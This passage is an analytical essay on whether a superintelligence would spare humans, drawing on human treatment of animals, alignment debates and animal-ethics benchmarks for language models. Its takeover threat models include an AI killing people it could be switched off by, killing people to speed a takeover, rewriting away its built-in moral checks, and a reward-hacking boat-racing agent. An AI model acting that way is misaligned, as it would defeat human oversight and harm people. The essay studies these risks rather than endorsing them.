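He used "kindness" to mean only enough concern to make a trivial effort, and he accepted that people kill cows when it helps them get something they want. His hope is therefore compatible with the cost view. He added that sparing humans would require almost no sacrifice from a rich enough AI.

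### Care that could go wrong

Soares accepted that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on humans in precisely the right way, they would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. He doubted that an AI would spend them that way. For example, it might grant people's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive theirs. It might also try to satisfy a baby's preferences without knowing whether the baby should grow up.

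Soares also doubted that humans are kind in the sense Christiano meant. He said he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them develop into creatures that understand friendship. He thought that people who met a young alien species would probably teach it their own values instead of fulfilling its desires. A stronger party with a tiny budget for weaker beings can easily spend it on something it likes better than giving them what they want.

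Christiano replied that most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. He argued that helping people without killing them does not require a perfect theory of what they want, because respecting their autonomy helps a great deal. By the end of the exchange, Soares was somewhat more open to the idea that an AI would keep people alive and alter them to suit itself.

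Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as it came to understand the world better. People once made offerings to gods and spirits. Their descendants stopped without feeling that they had become cruel, because they no longer saw the world in terms of gods and spirits. An AI might similarly stop seeing "the preferences of existing weak agents" as something sensible to care about. Christiano thought most people would reject the idea that longer reflection would lead humans to abandon existing creatures in this way.

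The treatment of animals gives Soares some support. Conservationists often value a species more than its individual members, and they poison rats on islands to save rare seabirds. One participant in the debate loathed factory farming and wished chickens well, but would not have minded a future without chickens. An AI with this attitude could preserve the human species with a few thousand people and feel no need to keep the other eight billion. But people, unlike animals, could explain what they want and object to the AI's plans, so an AI that cared about their preferences would have much less excuse for getting them wrong.

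Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky extend the argument in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Even people who want to preserve nature might edit out child-killing mosquitoes or the parasites that eat other animals alive, if they had the means. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s forever, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as examples of the many forms care could take, not as predictions.

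### A little sunlight

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that Soares leads, had earlier written about what an AI would give up by sparing Earth. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (Yudkowsky, 2024) responds to the claim that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system has so many other resources. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. If it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth, it would lose a tiny fraction of the energy it could collect.

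The size of that part follows from geometry. Sunlight spreads over a sphere whose radius is Earth's distance from the Sun (d, about 150 million kilometres), and Earth blocks a disc with its own radius (R, about 6,400 kilometres). The share that Earth intercepts is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or about one part in 2.2 billion.

Yudkowsky compares this with the wealth of Bernard Arnault, a French billionaire. The same share of Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and he will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Humans could not count on buying the sunlight either. Trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at producing everything, but the weaker side's work may still be worth less than the land or light it uses. When cars replaced horses, some owners no longer found their horses worth feeding.

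Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at about $100 million, more than a million times $77. Others said that humans would be asking to keep something they already had, which is easier to grant than a gift. But Arnault chooses his causes, and Yudkowsky's point is that whether Arnault wants to fund a given cause matters much more than how wealthy he is. One reader imagined a future AI telling humans that it had many other predecessors, all more impressive and all wanting their own planet.

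The essay assumes an AI that does not care about humans, so it does not refute Christiano, who was arguing about whether an AI would care slightly. But it does give the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth, which can be compared with his fractions. A millionth of the Sun's output would be about 2,200 times the sunlight Earth receives, and a billionth would be about twice what Earth receives. With a trillionth, Earth would get only about 1/450 of its current sunlight and would freeze.

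People could survive on less than a whole planet's sunlight. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380,000 gigawatts, more than 450 times that amount. If crops turned 1% of the light they received into food, feeding everyone would take 80,000 gigawatts, which is still less than a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI that could spare that trillionth could therefore keep people alive in some kind of shelter, though it could not keep Earth as it is.

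### One planet, one star or a galaxy

The power each of these fractions would provide depends heavily on how much the AI controls. The table gives that power for each fraction, assuming every star in the galaxy is as bright as the Sun.

| What the AI controls | A millionth of it | A trillionth of it |
|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches Earth | About a fifth of what human bodies use | Enough for about 1,700 human bodies |
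| The Sun's whole output | About 2,200 times Earth's sunlight | About 1/450 of Earth's sunlight |
| A galaxy of 100 billion stars | About 220 trillion times Earth's sunlight | About 220 million times Earth's sunlight |

An AI that devoted a trillionth of its power to humans would need the output of roughly 450 stars like the Sun for that share to match the sunlight Earth receives. Christiano had in mind an AI with cosmic resources, for which a trillionth would be ample.

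An AI still confined to Earth would have to give up much more to spare humans, because they occupy so much of what it could use. If it left them a millionth of Earth's land, about 149 square kilometres, each person would have about 180 square centimetres, roughly a quarter of the space that EU law requires for a hen in an enriched cage.

A patient AI that expected to control galaxies later might still spare humans, because the resources required would be a tiny part of everything it would ever own. The main drawback would then be delay. Christiano thought an AI that built industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate and kill people as a side effect, well before it put any collectors around the Sun. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow it down by closer to a month than a year.

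Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar estimate in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He thinks preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources. Keeping people alive in shelters would take even less, and keeping them only as computer emulations of their brains might take about a trillionth. But if the AI was impatient or racing against others, a month's delay might matter more to it than a billionth of its resources in the distant future.

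### What people spend on weaker beings

Christiano's first premise is easy to check roughly. World output in 2023 was about $106 trillion, so a millionth of it was about $106 million. According to the United Nations Environment Programme's *State of Finance for Nature 2026*, $220 billion went to "nature-based solutions" in 2023, meaning projects that protect, manage or restore ecosystems. That is about 0.2% of world output, or some 2,000 times Christiano's millionth.

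Much of that money serves people, since restored wetlands prevent floods and forests store carbon. But even if only 1% of it was meant to benefit wild animals for their own sake, that would be $2.2 billion, about 20 times the millionth.

No comparable worldwide total for spending on animal protection seems to exist, but parts of that spending are large enough to settle the question. The RSPCA, a British animal charity, spends more than £100 million a year, largely on pets and other rescued animals. Farmers in the EU keep about 257 million hens outside cages. This adds roughly €150 million a year to the cost of producing eggs, based on the leaked EU draft's low estimate of 60 cents per hen. Some shoppers buy these eggs for the taste, but many pay more because they care how hens live.

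Christiano was therefore right about the millionth, but the same accounts show how little such a budget can guarantee. UNEP estimates that $7.3 trillion, or about 7% of world output, went into activities that damage nature in 2023. Eco-Business' *Harmful investments outpace nature protection by 30 to 1* breaks this down into $4.9 trillion of private finance, mostly in industries such as energy and basic materials, and $2.4 trillion of harmful public subsidies. Hardly anyone spends this money in order to destroy nature, although the article describes it that way. People want electricity, food and transport, and the damage is a side effect. Christiano feared that humans would die in much the same way, as a by-product of an AI's industry.

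### A slight preference and a small share

One reader of Greenblatt's notes questioned whether an AI that cared slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still give them nothing because it always had a better use for the resources. Even a billionth of the reachable universe could be an entire galaxy, which an AI might not give up for a slight preference.

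Greenblatt answered that by slight care he meant a willingness to give up roughly a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He thought such care was fairly natural, since even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His reply makes the argument consistent, but the argument then depends on an AI having this particular kind of care.

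He thinks there is about an 85% chance that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 20% chance that this motivation, if it existed, would not be enough. Together, these give about a 70% chance that the AI would have such a motivation and that it would be enough. After adding other dangers, he estimates that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Redwood Research presents these figures as rough guesses. A commenter who accepted the structure of the argument gave only a 10–15% chance that an AI would care even a little.

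Greenblatt guessed that about 60% of his hope that an AI would be motivated to keep humans alive came from trade, for example with aliens who might pay it to do so, and 40% from the AI's own concern for humans. People's treatment of animals is relevant only to the AI's own concern.

An AI's small preferences about humans may also be unkind. Another participant in the 2023 debate asked why an AI with one part in a trillion of kindness would not also have one part in a trillion of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. People have paid to rescue dogs, but also to watch them attack bulls. Christiano agreed that an AI might want things for humans that humans would hate, but said he was answering only the claim that it would be indifferent to them.

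### Kindness without doubt

Even if Christiano is right, his argument does not show that moral doubt restrains the powerful, because he uses "kindness" to mean a preference. A person who likes elephants and is certain that they suffer may pay to protect them without any doubt about their moral status. Someone else may be very unsure whether shrimps matter and still have no wish to help them.

The spending figures mostly reflect preferences of this kind. Conservation money often goes to animals such as elephants and pandas, whose sentience few people question, and to forests and wetlands, which feel nothing. Spending on the welfare of shrimps, crabs and insects comes closer to showing how people treat animals that may or may not be sentient, but it seems to be a very small part of the total.

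Moral uncertainty could produce a budget like Christiano's if an agent divided its resources among moral views in proportion to its credence in each. An AI with a credence of one in a million that humans matter would then set aside a millionth of its resources for them. An agent that follows the condition p × h > c instead makes an all-or-nothing choice about whether to spare humans.

Suppose that losing the Sun's whole output would count as a loss of 1 to the AI. Leaving Earth its sunlight then costs 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. With p at one in a million, the AI should spare Earth if h is more than

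4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ ÷ 10⁻⁶ = 0.00045.

For humans to survive, a morally uncertain AI would have to think that destroying humanity, if humans matter, is at least as bad as losing about 1/2,200 of the Sun's output. That seems like a low bar to people. An AI with ambitious plans for the energy might disagree, or might accept the conclusion without being motivated by it.

### When the harm is useful

Spending a little on weaker beings can prevent harm that gains the stronger party almost nothing, but it prevents much less of the harm that the stronger party finds useful. People spend well over a millionth of world output on weaker beings and still kill about 88 billion farmed land animals a year because they want the meat.

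A large total also doesn't ensure that every group receives the little it needs. On the earlier figures, housing Britain's remaining caged hens in barns would raise costs by up to £12 million a year, about four millionths of a national output of roughly £3 trillion. People in Britain spend far more than that on animals they like better, yet the hens are still in cages. Humans might have a stronger claim on an AI than hens have on egg producers, because humans created it. But if the AI had its own favourites among weaker beings, its total spending on weaker beings would be weak evidence of how it treated humans.

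Killing people could also be much more useful to an AI during a takeover than afterwards. Christiano thought the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover was conflict between powerful AIs. Moving a few days faster could give one of these AIs a much larger share of what they could eventually gain, though it would hardly change the total. A weaker AI might also kill people because it could not otherwise be sure of stopping them. Greenblatt agrees that a very small motivation to keep humans alive would do little to prevent such deaths.

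Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* (2026), gives this danger more weight. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, and thinks an AI's industry is unlikely to kill people incidentally while they stand by, because humans would fight back. If their resistance could threaten the AI's plans, sparing them would put far more at risk for the AI than one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

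## Where the comparison with a superintelligence fails

A superintelligence would differ from humans in what it wanted from weaker beings, where its morals came from, and who could correct it. Some of these differences make restraint more likely than human treatment of animals suggests, and others make it less likely.

### Habitat loss instead of farming

People farm animals to eat them. A superintelligence would have little use for human bodies, but it might want the land people live on, the energy they use, or security against them. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) describes the danger as indifference rather than malevolence, and suggests that the indifference may grow with the gap in intelligence. What happens to wild animals when people want something from their habitat is therefore a closer parallel than farming.

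Deep-sea mining companies, for example, want metal and endanger animals they have nothing against. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which publishes the Red List of threatened species, assessed 201 species of snails, mussels and other molluscs that live around hot vents on the ocean floor and found that the spread of mining puts 125 of them at risk of extinction, according to ABC Color's *La actualización de la Lista Roja eleva a más de 49.500* (2026).

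People have changed habitats on a vast scale. Science News' *1 million species are under threat* reports that tropical farmland grew by 100 million hectares between 1980 and 2000, an area about the size of Egypt, and that human activity has altered about 66% of the ocean's surface. *Wildlife Populations Have Plunged Globally, But Some Buck the Trend* (Price, 2026) reports that monitored populations of wild vertebrates shrank by an average of 73% from 1970 to 2022. This figure averages the changes in separate populations, so it doesn't mean that 73% of the animals have gone.

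Complete extinction is much rarer. Kristen Saban and John Wiens analysed data on almost 2 million species and counted 912 that had died out in the past 500 years, or about one in 2,200. Other species must have disappeared before anyone described them. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, reports that most of the 912 lived on islands, where rats, pigs, goats and other animals people had introduced often wiped them out. On continents the main cause was habitat loss, which is also the main threat today. Extinction rates for plants, arthropods and land vertebrates peaked about a century ago, and Wiens attributes part of the decline since then to conservation.

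In December 2026 the IUCN Red List classed 50,633 of the 180,090 species it covered as threatened. 5-tv.ru's *Земля вымирает* ("The Earth is dying out") compares this with about 40,000 five years earlier, but IUCN has also been assessing more species. An earlier edition, which Down To Earth's *SOE 2026* (2026) cites, listed 47,187 of 169,420 species as threatened. The threatened share was 28% in both editions.

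People have therefore let most species survive in much smaller numbers. The numbat, a small Australian marsupial, fell to about 300 animals after introduced cats and foxes spread. Conservationists have brought the population back to between 2,000 and 3,000, which ABC Color lists among the year's good news stories. But numbats still occupy only 0.04% of their former range. If humans were left with that share of the world's land, they would have about 60,000 square kilometres, slightly more than Croatia.

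This difference makes restraint less likely. A slaughterhouse worker has to handle every pig, so a law can require stunning and an inspector can check that it happens. A mining company never has to ask whether the snails feel anything, and most animal welfare laws don't cover habitat. The difference would help humans in one respect, because an AI with no use for their bodies would have no reason to breed billions of them in confinement.

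### Trade and threats

An AI would at first depend on humans for electricity, computer chips and repairs, so humans could bargain with it or punish it for treating them badly. Pigs have never been able to do either with farmers.

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, thinks this is because humans can't communicate with ants, not because ants have nothing useful to offer. She estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about $3 worth of food a day and could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. But people can't tell the ants what to do, so they can't hire them. Nor can they offer to spare ants that leave the kitchen, though both sides would benefit. An AI could make such offers to people. Grace accepts, however, that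 humans might eventually have less to offer an AI than ants could offer humans.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that a capable AI would cooperate with humans only as long as it benefited. He expects that benefit to end eventually, and notes that people rarely cooperate with ravens.

Being able to retaliate might not help humans. Animals that threatened people have often fared badly. For example, people exterminated wolves across much of Europe and North America. An AI that humans could still switch off would have a reason to behave well, but also a reason to get rid of them.

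Bargaining power thus makes restraint more likely, at least early on, but this restraint doesn't come from moral doubt. An AI that humans can still hurt is not yet a dominant agent, and its good conduct then would be poor evidence of how it would behave once it became dominant.

### Speaking for oneself

Descartes treated animals' lack of language as a sign that they don't think, and newborn babies could not tell surgeons what they felt. Humans can describe their pain in detail, explain why it matters and answer objections. This ability should raise an AI's credence that humans are sentient, and it is probably the best reason to expect an AI to treat humans better than humans have treated animals.

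Speech has not always protected people from other people, however. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, published a widely read account of his life in 1789, but Britain did not abolish its slave trade until 1807, or slavery in most of its colonies until the 1830s. Slave owners had heard plenty of testimony by then, but testimony helped to end slavery mainly by persuading other people, who cared and could put pressure on Parliament.

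An AI might also doubt what people say about their pain. It could trace every word back to brain activity without assuming that the person felt anything, much as Descartes explained animals' movements. Some philosophers already argue that consciousness, as people ordinarily understand it, is an illusion, and an AI with no experiences of its own might find this easy to believe. If it had learned to talk from human writing, it would also know that a system can produce moving descriptions of pain just by learning how people describe it.

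### Beings that rank above humans

An AI could accept that people suffer and still rank them low. Most philosophers hold that nothing has higher moral standing than a human, but Eric Schwitzgebel describes three ways in which something might (Schwitzgebel, *Superhuman Moral Standing*):

- **It has more of what makes humans matter**, such as a capacity for happiness, reasoning or friendship. Schwitzgebel sees an obstacle here, because we don't think that people who feel more joy or reason better matter more than others. Plausibly, everyone above some threshold has equal standing. A superintelligence would then be our equal, however far above the threshold it was.
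- **It has an important capacity that humans lack** and can't even conceive of, just as a sea turtle can't understand cryptocurrency.
- **Nobody can count it as one person.** If an AI can split into a hundred copies and merge again, it is unclear whether its interests should count as one person's or a hundred people's.

*The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023) asks whether people should admit that superhuman AIs ought to be saved before humans in an emergency, as we would save a baby before a dog in a house fire. But a fire forces a choice, and someone who would save the baby can still think it wrong to kill dogs whenever that would slightly benefit a baby. Higher standing might therefore give an AI priority in a real conflict without entitling it to destroy humans.

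In the condition p × h > c, the AI's higher standing doesn't change h but raises c, because the resources that humans use could support beings that matter more. This makes restraint less likely. A threshold protects humans only if the AI sets it below them, and an AI might set it just low enough to include every AI, as people have usually done for humans.

Jean-Paul Van Belle of the University of Cape Town is more hopeful. In *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (Van Belle, 2026), he lists eight moral principles that a sentient superintelligence might hold and rates his confidence in each. He admits he has no empirical evidence for them and offers the ratings to invite discussion.

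He is highly confident that a superintelligence would follow a precautionary principle and protect beings of lower or unknown sentience. His example of the principle is Britain's 2022 Act. He is equally confident that a superintelligence would put its own needs above those of humans. Britain followed both principles when it recognised lobsters as sentient but required nothing of restaurants. If a superintelligence combined them in the same way, humans could expect only level 1 restraint.

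Another of Van Belle's principles, which he calls "recurprocity", is that a superintelligence might treat humans well in the hope that its more powerful successors would treat it well. This resembles Vinge's "Meta-Golden Rule". It would give a superintelligence a selfish reason for restraint that farmers never had, but only if it expected successors that it could not control and that would follow its example.

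### An end to the doubt

People have argued for more than two decades about what the trout experiments show. A superintelligence might settle such questions quickly. If it concluded that humans are not conscious, it would lose one of the main reasons to spare them. If it concluded that they are, p would rise, but the human treatment of pigs shows that an agent may harm a being even when it no longer doubts that the being can suffer.

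It might settle the moral question too. Some people expect that a more intelligent AI would also be more moral, just as humans have gradually extended their concern from family and tribe to strangers. Hendrycks points out that anyone who relies on this for safety has to believe three things:

1. Moral claims can be true or false, and reasoning can discover which are true.
2. The true ones are good for humans if AIs act on them.
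3. AIs that know about morality will base their decisions on it.

He thinks all three may be true but that it would be foolish to bet humanity's future on them. Someone who gave each an independent 70% chance would have only about 34% confidence that all three are true.

True morality might not be good for humans. Utilitarians believe that people should maximise total happiness. An AI that agreed might decide that humans use too much space and energy, and replace them with AIs that turn the same resources into more pleasure. An AI that followed Kant might refuse to kill people but not care whether they flourished. John Rawls proposed that people choose the rules of society without knowing what position they would have in it. Hendrycks remarks that people who try this exercise rarely consider that they might turn out to be a cow, and an AI might leave out humans in the same way.

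A very inclusive morality could also be dangerous. There are about 2.5 million ants for every human, so an AI that decided an ant counts as much as a person could put the interests of ants ahead of ours.

Van Belle has only low confidence that morality improves as sentience increases, so it is unclear how an AI would act once it settled its moral doubts. Whatever it concluded, doubt would no longer restrain it.

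### Excuses

People tend to see slightly less of a mind in animals they are about to eat. *Speciesist bias in AI* (2022) describes how societies use "moral disengagement", or ways of suspending their usual moral standards, to treat farm animals far worse than pets with similar capacities. An AI that didn't eat meat would have no need to justify eating it, which should make restraint toward humans more likely, but probably not by much, because the bias is small.

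An AI might have other biases. Hendrycks describes a program trained to play a boat-racing game by being rewarded for its score. Its designers wanted it to finish the race quickly, but it learned to circle and hit the same three targets repeatedly, crashing into other boats and catching fire. A more intelligent system trained to achieve goals might learn to interpret evidence about humans in whatever way let it continue its task.

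A superintelligence might also become good at justifying what it did. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, treat this ability as one mark of superintelligence. They model their "Shepherd Test" on how humans treat animals. The test places a powerful AI among weaker agents, such as a household robot among simpler robots. To pass, the AI must care for the weaker agents, control them, use them for its own purposes and morally justify its behaviour.

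The proposal is hard to accept as a test of safety. Its formal version requires high scores for control, use and self-preservation, but only a limited amount of care. An AI that treated people as farmers treat sheep could pass, yet Bouneffouf and his co-authors write that an AI that passed would actively avoid "domesticating" humans. Their account of people is more convincing. Humans love some animals, eat others and produce moral theories that permit both, so an AI's skill at moral argument would be weak evidence of how it would treat us.

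### Knowing that something is wrong

Suppose an AI has no biases and correctly concludes that destroying humanity would probably be wrong. It might still do it.

A belief describes how things are, while a desire moves an agent to change or preserve them. The belief that a bridge is unsafe keeps drivers off it only because they want to live. According to Hume's followers, moral beliefs work the same way, so the belief that killing humans is wrong restrains only an agent that wants to avoid doing wrong. An AI could know human morality without wanting to follow it, just as a scholar can know every rule of a religion without wanting to obey any of them.

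Other philosophers think nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without some motivation to avoid it. They would say an AI with no such motivation doesn't really believe that killing humans is wrong, and only knows that people call it wrong. That may be the better description of the AI, but it would make no difference to the humans. Even if these philosophers are right, the motivation can be weak, as it is in the many people who feel guilty about eating bacon and eat it anyway.

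Moral uncertainty weakens the connection further. A woman who loves her dog will protect him without thinking about morality. To protect something that may not matter, an agent needs a more abstract motive, the wish to avoid acts that might be wrong. Perhaps many kind people are gentle with dogs but never think about shrimp because they have little of this wish.

We can add motivation to the condition for restraint. Let m be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the agent cares about avoiding a possible wrong. The agent spares the being if

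m × p × h > c.

In the first section's example, where p × h is 10 and c is 2, the agent holds back only if m is more than 0.2. If m is 0.1, the agent goes ahead even though all its beliefs are correct. If m is 0, no evidence about humans and no moral argument will change its decision.

Hendrycks notes that people's selfish motives often outweigh their moral ones, and that the same could be true of AIs. Humans and AIs may therefore both have a gap between knowledge and motivation, but its size could vary more among AIs. Nearly all humans care at least a little about doing right, because they have similar brains and grow up among other people. An AI's m could be anywhere from 0 to 1, and its designers might in principle make it higher than any human's. We can't tell from the comparison with humans what value to expect.

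### Where an AI's sympathies would come from

Humans evolved much of their concern for others, partly through kin selection, in which genes for helping relatives spread because relatives often carry the same genes. Full siblings share half their genes on average, so a gene for helping a sibling can spread if the sibling gains more than twice what the helper loses. Human sympathy probably began with family and allies and later extended to pets and other animals.

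Humans and AIs have no such family tie. Hendrycks points out that we are far more closely related to cows than to any AI, and that we wouldn't want AIs to treat us as we treat cows. If AIs did develop loyalty to kin, their kin would be other AIs. Van Belle agrees that humans shouldn't count on special treatment for having created the AI.

Hendrycks also expects evolution to make AIs selfish. He argues that companies and armies will compete, and that AIs with weaker scruples will do better because they have more options. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" can do things that an AI with the rule "don't break the law" can't. This argument depends on competition, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that had defeated all its rivals, though competition might have shaped it earlier. People also choose which AIs to build and copy, and they may prefer gentle ones, as breeders did with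 dogs.

An AI might get its sympathies from the text it is trained on. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes recipes for live lobster and manuals on pig farming as well as Bentham's footnote on animal suffering. *Speciesist bias in AI* argues that AI applications perpetuate people's bias against animals. An AI could learn from these texts that the strong use the weak whenever it suits them, or that thoughtful people have long condemned this. Further training could strengthen either lesson, and tests of current models offer some early evidence of which one they have learned.

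Van Belle proposes that developers reduce hateful, exploitative and violent material to the minimum an AI needs to understand the world. Developers could easily agree on hate speech, but they would also have to decide whether a lobster recipe is exploitative. Most would probably apply the same standards that now allow cooks to boil lobsters.

The lack of evolved empathy makes restraint less likely, but the effect of training on human texts could go either way.

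### Who would object

Campaigners such as Ruth Harrison often began the reforms that helped animals. They could disagree with those in power and survive, and they could use newspapers, elections and courts that the industry didn't control.

A single superintelligence might have no equivalent of human dissent over the treatment of animals. Even if it ran as a million copies, they would all have much the same values and make the same mistakes, so they would offer little more dissent than one copy would. This makes restraint towards humans less likely, unless there are several superintelligences or someone builds disagreement into the AI.

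Van Belle is highly confident that superintelligences in a community would differ in their morals more than humans do. Some would then be kinder than any human, but others would be crueller, and the kind ones would need a way to restrain the crueller ones.

Hendrycks describes a moral parliament, which is a way to build disagreement into a single AI. The AI gives each moral theory a number of imaginary delegates in proportion to its credence in the theory, and the delegates bargain and vote. In his example, utilitarianism has 40% of the seats, Kant's ethics 30% and virtue ethics 30%. The utilitarian delegates might want to replace humans with happier beings, which the Kantians would strongly oppose. But the utilitarians also care a great deal about humans having enjoyable lives, which the Kantians don't insist on, so the two groups could agree to let humans live and make them as happy as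 possible.

In this example, moral uncertainty protects humans better than either of those theories would alone, but it does so because designers built the AI to bargain in this way. People who are unsure about animals don't seem to use any such procedure. The result also depends on which theories are represented in the parliament, and an AI that could rewrite itself might abolish the parliament once it became inconvenient.

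### Time and finality

Reforms for animals have often taken decades, whereas a superintelligence might work through the equivalent of centuries of moral debate in a few days. But if it acted before reflecting, no humans would be left to benefit from its conclusions.

Wild species can recover when people protect them in time. Hunting had reduced sei whales to about 15,000 adults by the mid-1970s. They have recovered to around 45,000 since countries began protecting them, though this may still be 50–70% below their number in 1956, according to Down To Earth's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery*. The Arabian oryx, a desert antelope, died out in the wild in the 1970s, but people had kept and bred some in captivity, and more than 1,200 adults now live in the wild again. The slender-billed curlew, a wading bird last seen in Morocco in 1995, had no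 captive population to return from, and IUCN now lists it as extinct.

Hendrycks worries that a powerful AI could make moral errors permanent even if everyone survived. An AI built in the 1960s would have taken on that decade's prejudices, and today's values probably have serious flaws too. An AI that permanently adopted people's present attitude to weaker beings might apply it to humans.

Finality can also favour restraint, because it gives a cautious agent a reason to wait. Suppose that p is 0.1, h is 100 and sparing humans for good would cost 50. The expected wrong is only 10, so the AI should not spare them. But suppose it could find out for certain whether humans matter by leaving them alone for a year, at a cost of 2. There is a 0.1 chance that they would turn out to matter, in which case it would spare them and pay the 50. The expected cost of waiting is

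2 + 0.1 × 50 = 7,

which is less than 10, so the AI should wait.

Van Belle's "insurance" principle is similar. He is highly confident that a superintelligence would preserve older species in case their loss destroyed something valuable, such as kinds of experience that only a biological body can have. People sometimes protect rare species for reasons like this. But the protection lasts only until the AI has its answer, and in the example there is a 90% chance that it then goes ahead.

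### Why the differences don't add up

The table gives the effect of each difference compared with what the animal record alone would lead us to expect.

| Difference | Effect on restraint | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| An AI would want land, energy or security, not meat | Less likely | Whether it can easily get them elsewhere |
| Humans can bargain and retaliate | More likely at first, perhaps less likely later | How long the AI needs humans or fears them |
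| Humans can describe what they feel | More likely | Whether the AI believes them |
| An AI might rank itself above humans | Less likely | Where it puts the threshold for full standing |
| An AI might settle the doubt | Either | What it concludes |
| An AI has no appetite for meat to excuse | Slightly more likely | What biases its training gives it |
| An AI's moral motivation could be far weaker or stronger than a human's | Either | How its designers train it |
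| An AI has no evolved empathy | Less likely | Whether training supplies a substitute |
| An AI learns from texts that practise and condemn cruelty | Either | Which lesson further training strengthens |
| A single AI may face no dissenters or courts | Less likely | Whether there are rival AIs or built-in disagreement |
| Extinction is final | Later reform impossible, but more reason to wait | Whether the AI reflects before it acts |

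Counting the rows for and against would be misleading, because nobody knows how large each effect is and some can cancel others entirely. If human testimony raised p from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected wrong would be nine times as large, but an AI with m = 0 would ignore it, as would one that thought human suffering counted for nothing. Some effects apply at different times. Bargaining, for example, helps humans mainly before the AI becomes dominant. Several effects depend on the same decisions by developers. A company rushing to build an AI before its rivals could easily produce one with weak moral motivation, new biases and no built-in disagreement.

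## Testing how present AI systems treat beings of doubtful status

Several of these uncertainties concern how training affects an AI, and researchers can already study this in the language models behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT. This reduces the need to rely on analogies with people, because anyone can ask a model about shrimp or give it a task in which an animal is in the way.

The essay *Moral patienthood* argues that animals are a better test than other AIs. Developers may be training models to say that AIs aren't conscious, so a model's treatment of another AI reveals little about how it treats beings it thinks might matter. Animals also come up in everyday requests, such as for a chicken recipe, where the user's wishes conflict with the animal's interests.

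### How the Animal Harm Benchmark works

Two different tests have been called the Animal Harm Benchmark. Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animals, explains that the first, presented in 2025, estimated the risk that a model's text would lead to animals being harmed. The second, which its makers renamed ANIMA in May 2026, measures how well a model reasons about animals.

ANIMA began with 26 questions and now has 115, largely because its makers added other languages. The questions cover topics such as farming, wildlife management and newly discovered species. Some contain blanks that software fills with different animals, so that a model answers the same question about each. Each question is tagged with some of 13 criteria, and a second model judges whether the answer passes each of them. The score is the average, from 0 to 1. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores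 badly.

Inspect Evals' *ANIMA*, the test's page in a public collection of AI evaluations, gives results for four models from 2025 on an earlier version of the questions:

| Criterion | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 Fast | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unwarranted certainty | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Offers less harmful options that cost little more | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
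| Acknowledges evidence of sentience | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Takes precautions with unfamiliar beings | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| **Overall** | **0.64** | **0.64** | **0.68** | **0.78** |

All four models were good at expressing uncertainty and much worse at recommending precautions for unfamiliar beings. The two criteria don't always apply to the same questions, so a model may have admitted doubt in one answer and failed to recommend precautions in another. Still, the models' doubt did not reliably lead to caution, even in writing. The criterion on less harmful options covers only options that cost little more, so a model can pass it without recommending that anyone give up much.

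Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, did best overall among newer models on a leaderboard for tests of this kind. Some small models beat much more capable ones, so more capable models don't always show more concern for animals.

ANIMA scores are hard to interpret. *An empirical review of the Animal Harm Benchmark ANIMA* (2026) tested five versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model. The reviewer told one version to be an "orthodox Cartesian dualist", and it described cows as mindless automata. The reviewer told another to reject discrimination between species. The benchmark ranked the five versions correctly, but all the scores fell between about 0.56 and 0.84. Qwen with no special instructions scored 0.79, although it often recommended using animals for food and clothing without mentioning their interests.

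The reviewer had first told Qwen to be a "speciesist", someone who discriminates by species, but its answers then showed slightly *more* concern for animals. The reviewer suspects that moral vocabulary triggers the careful answers that developers train models to give. If so, a test that uses such vocabulary will make a model look more considerate than it is in ordinary use.

### Alien organisms and digital minds

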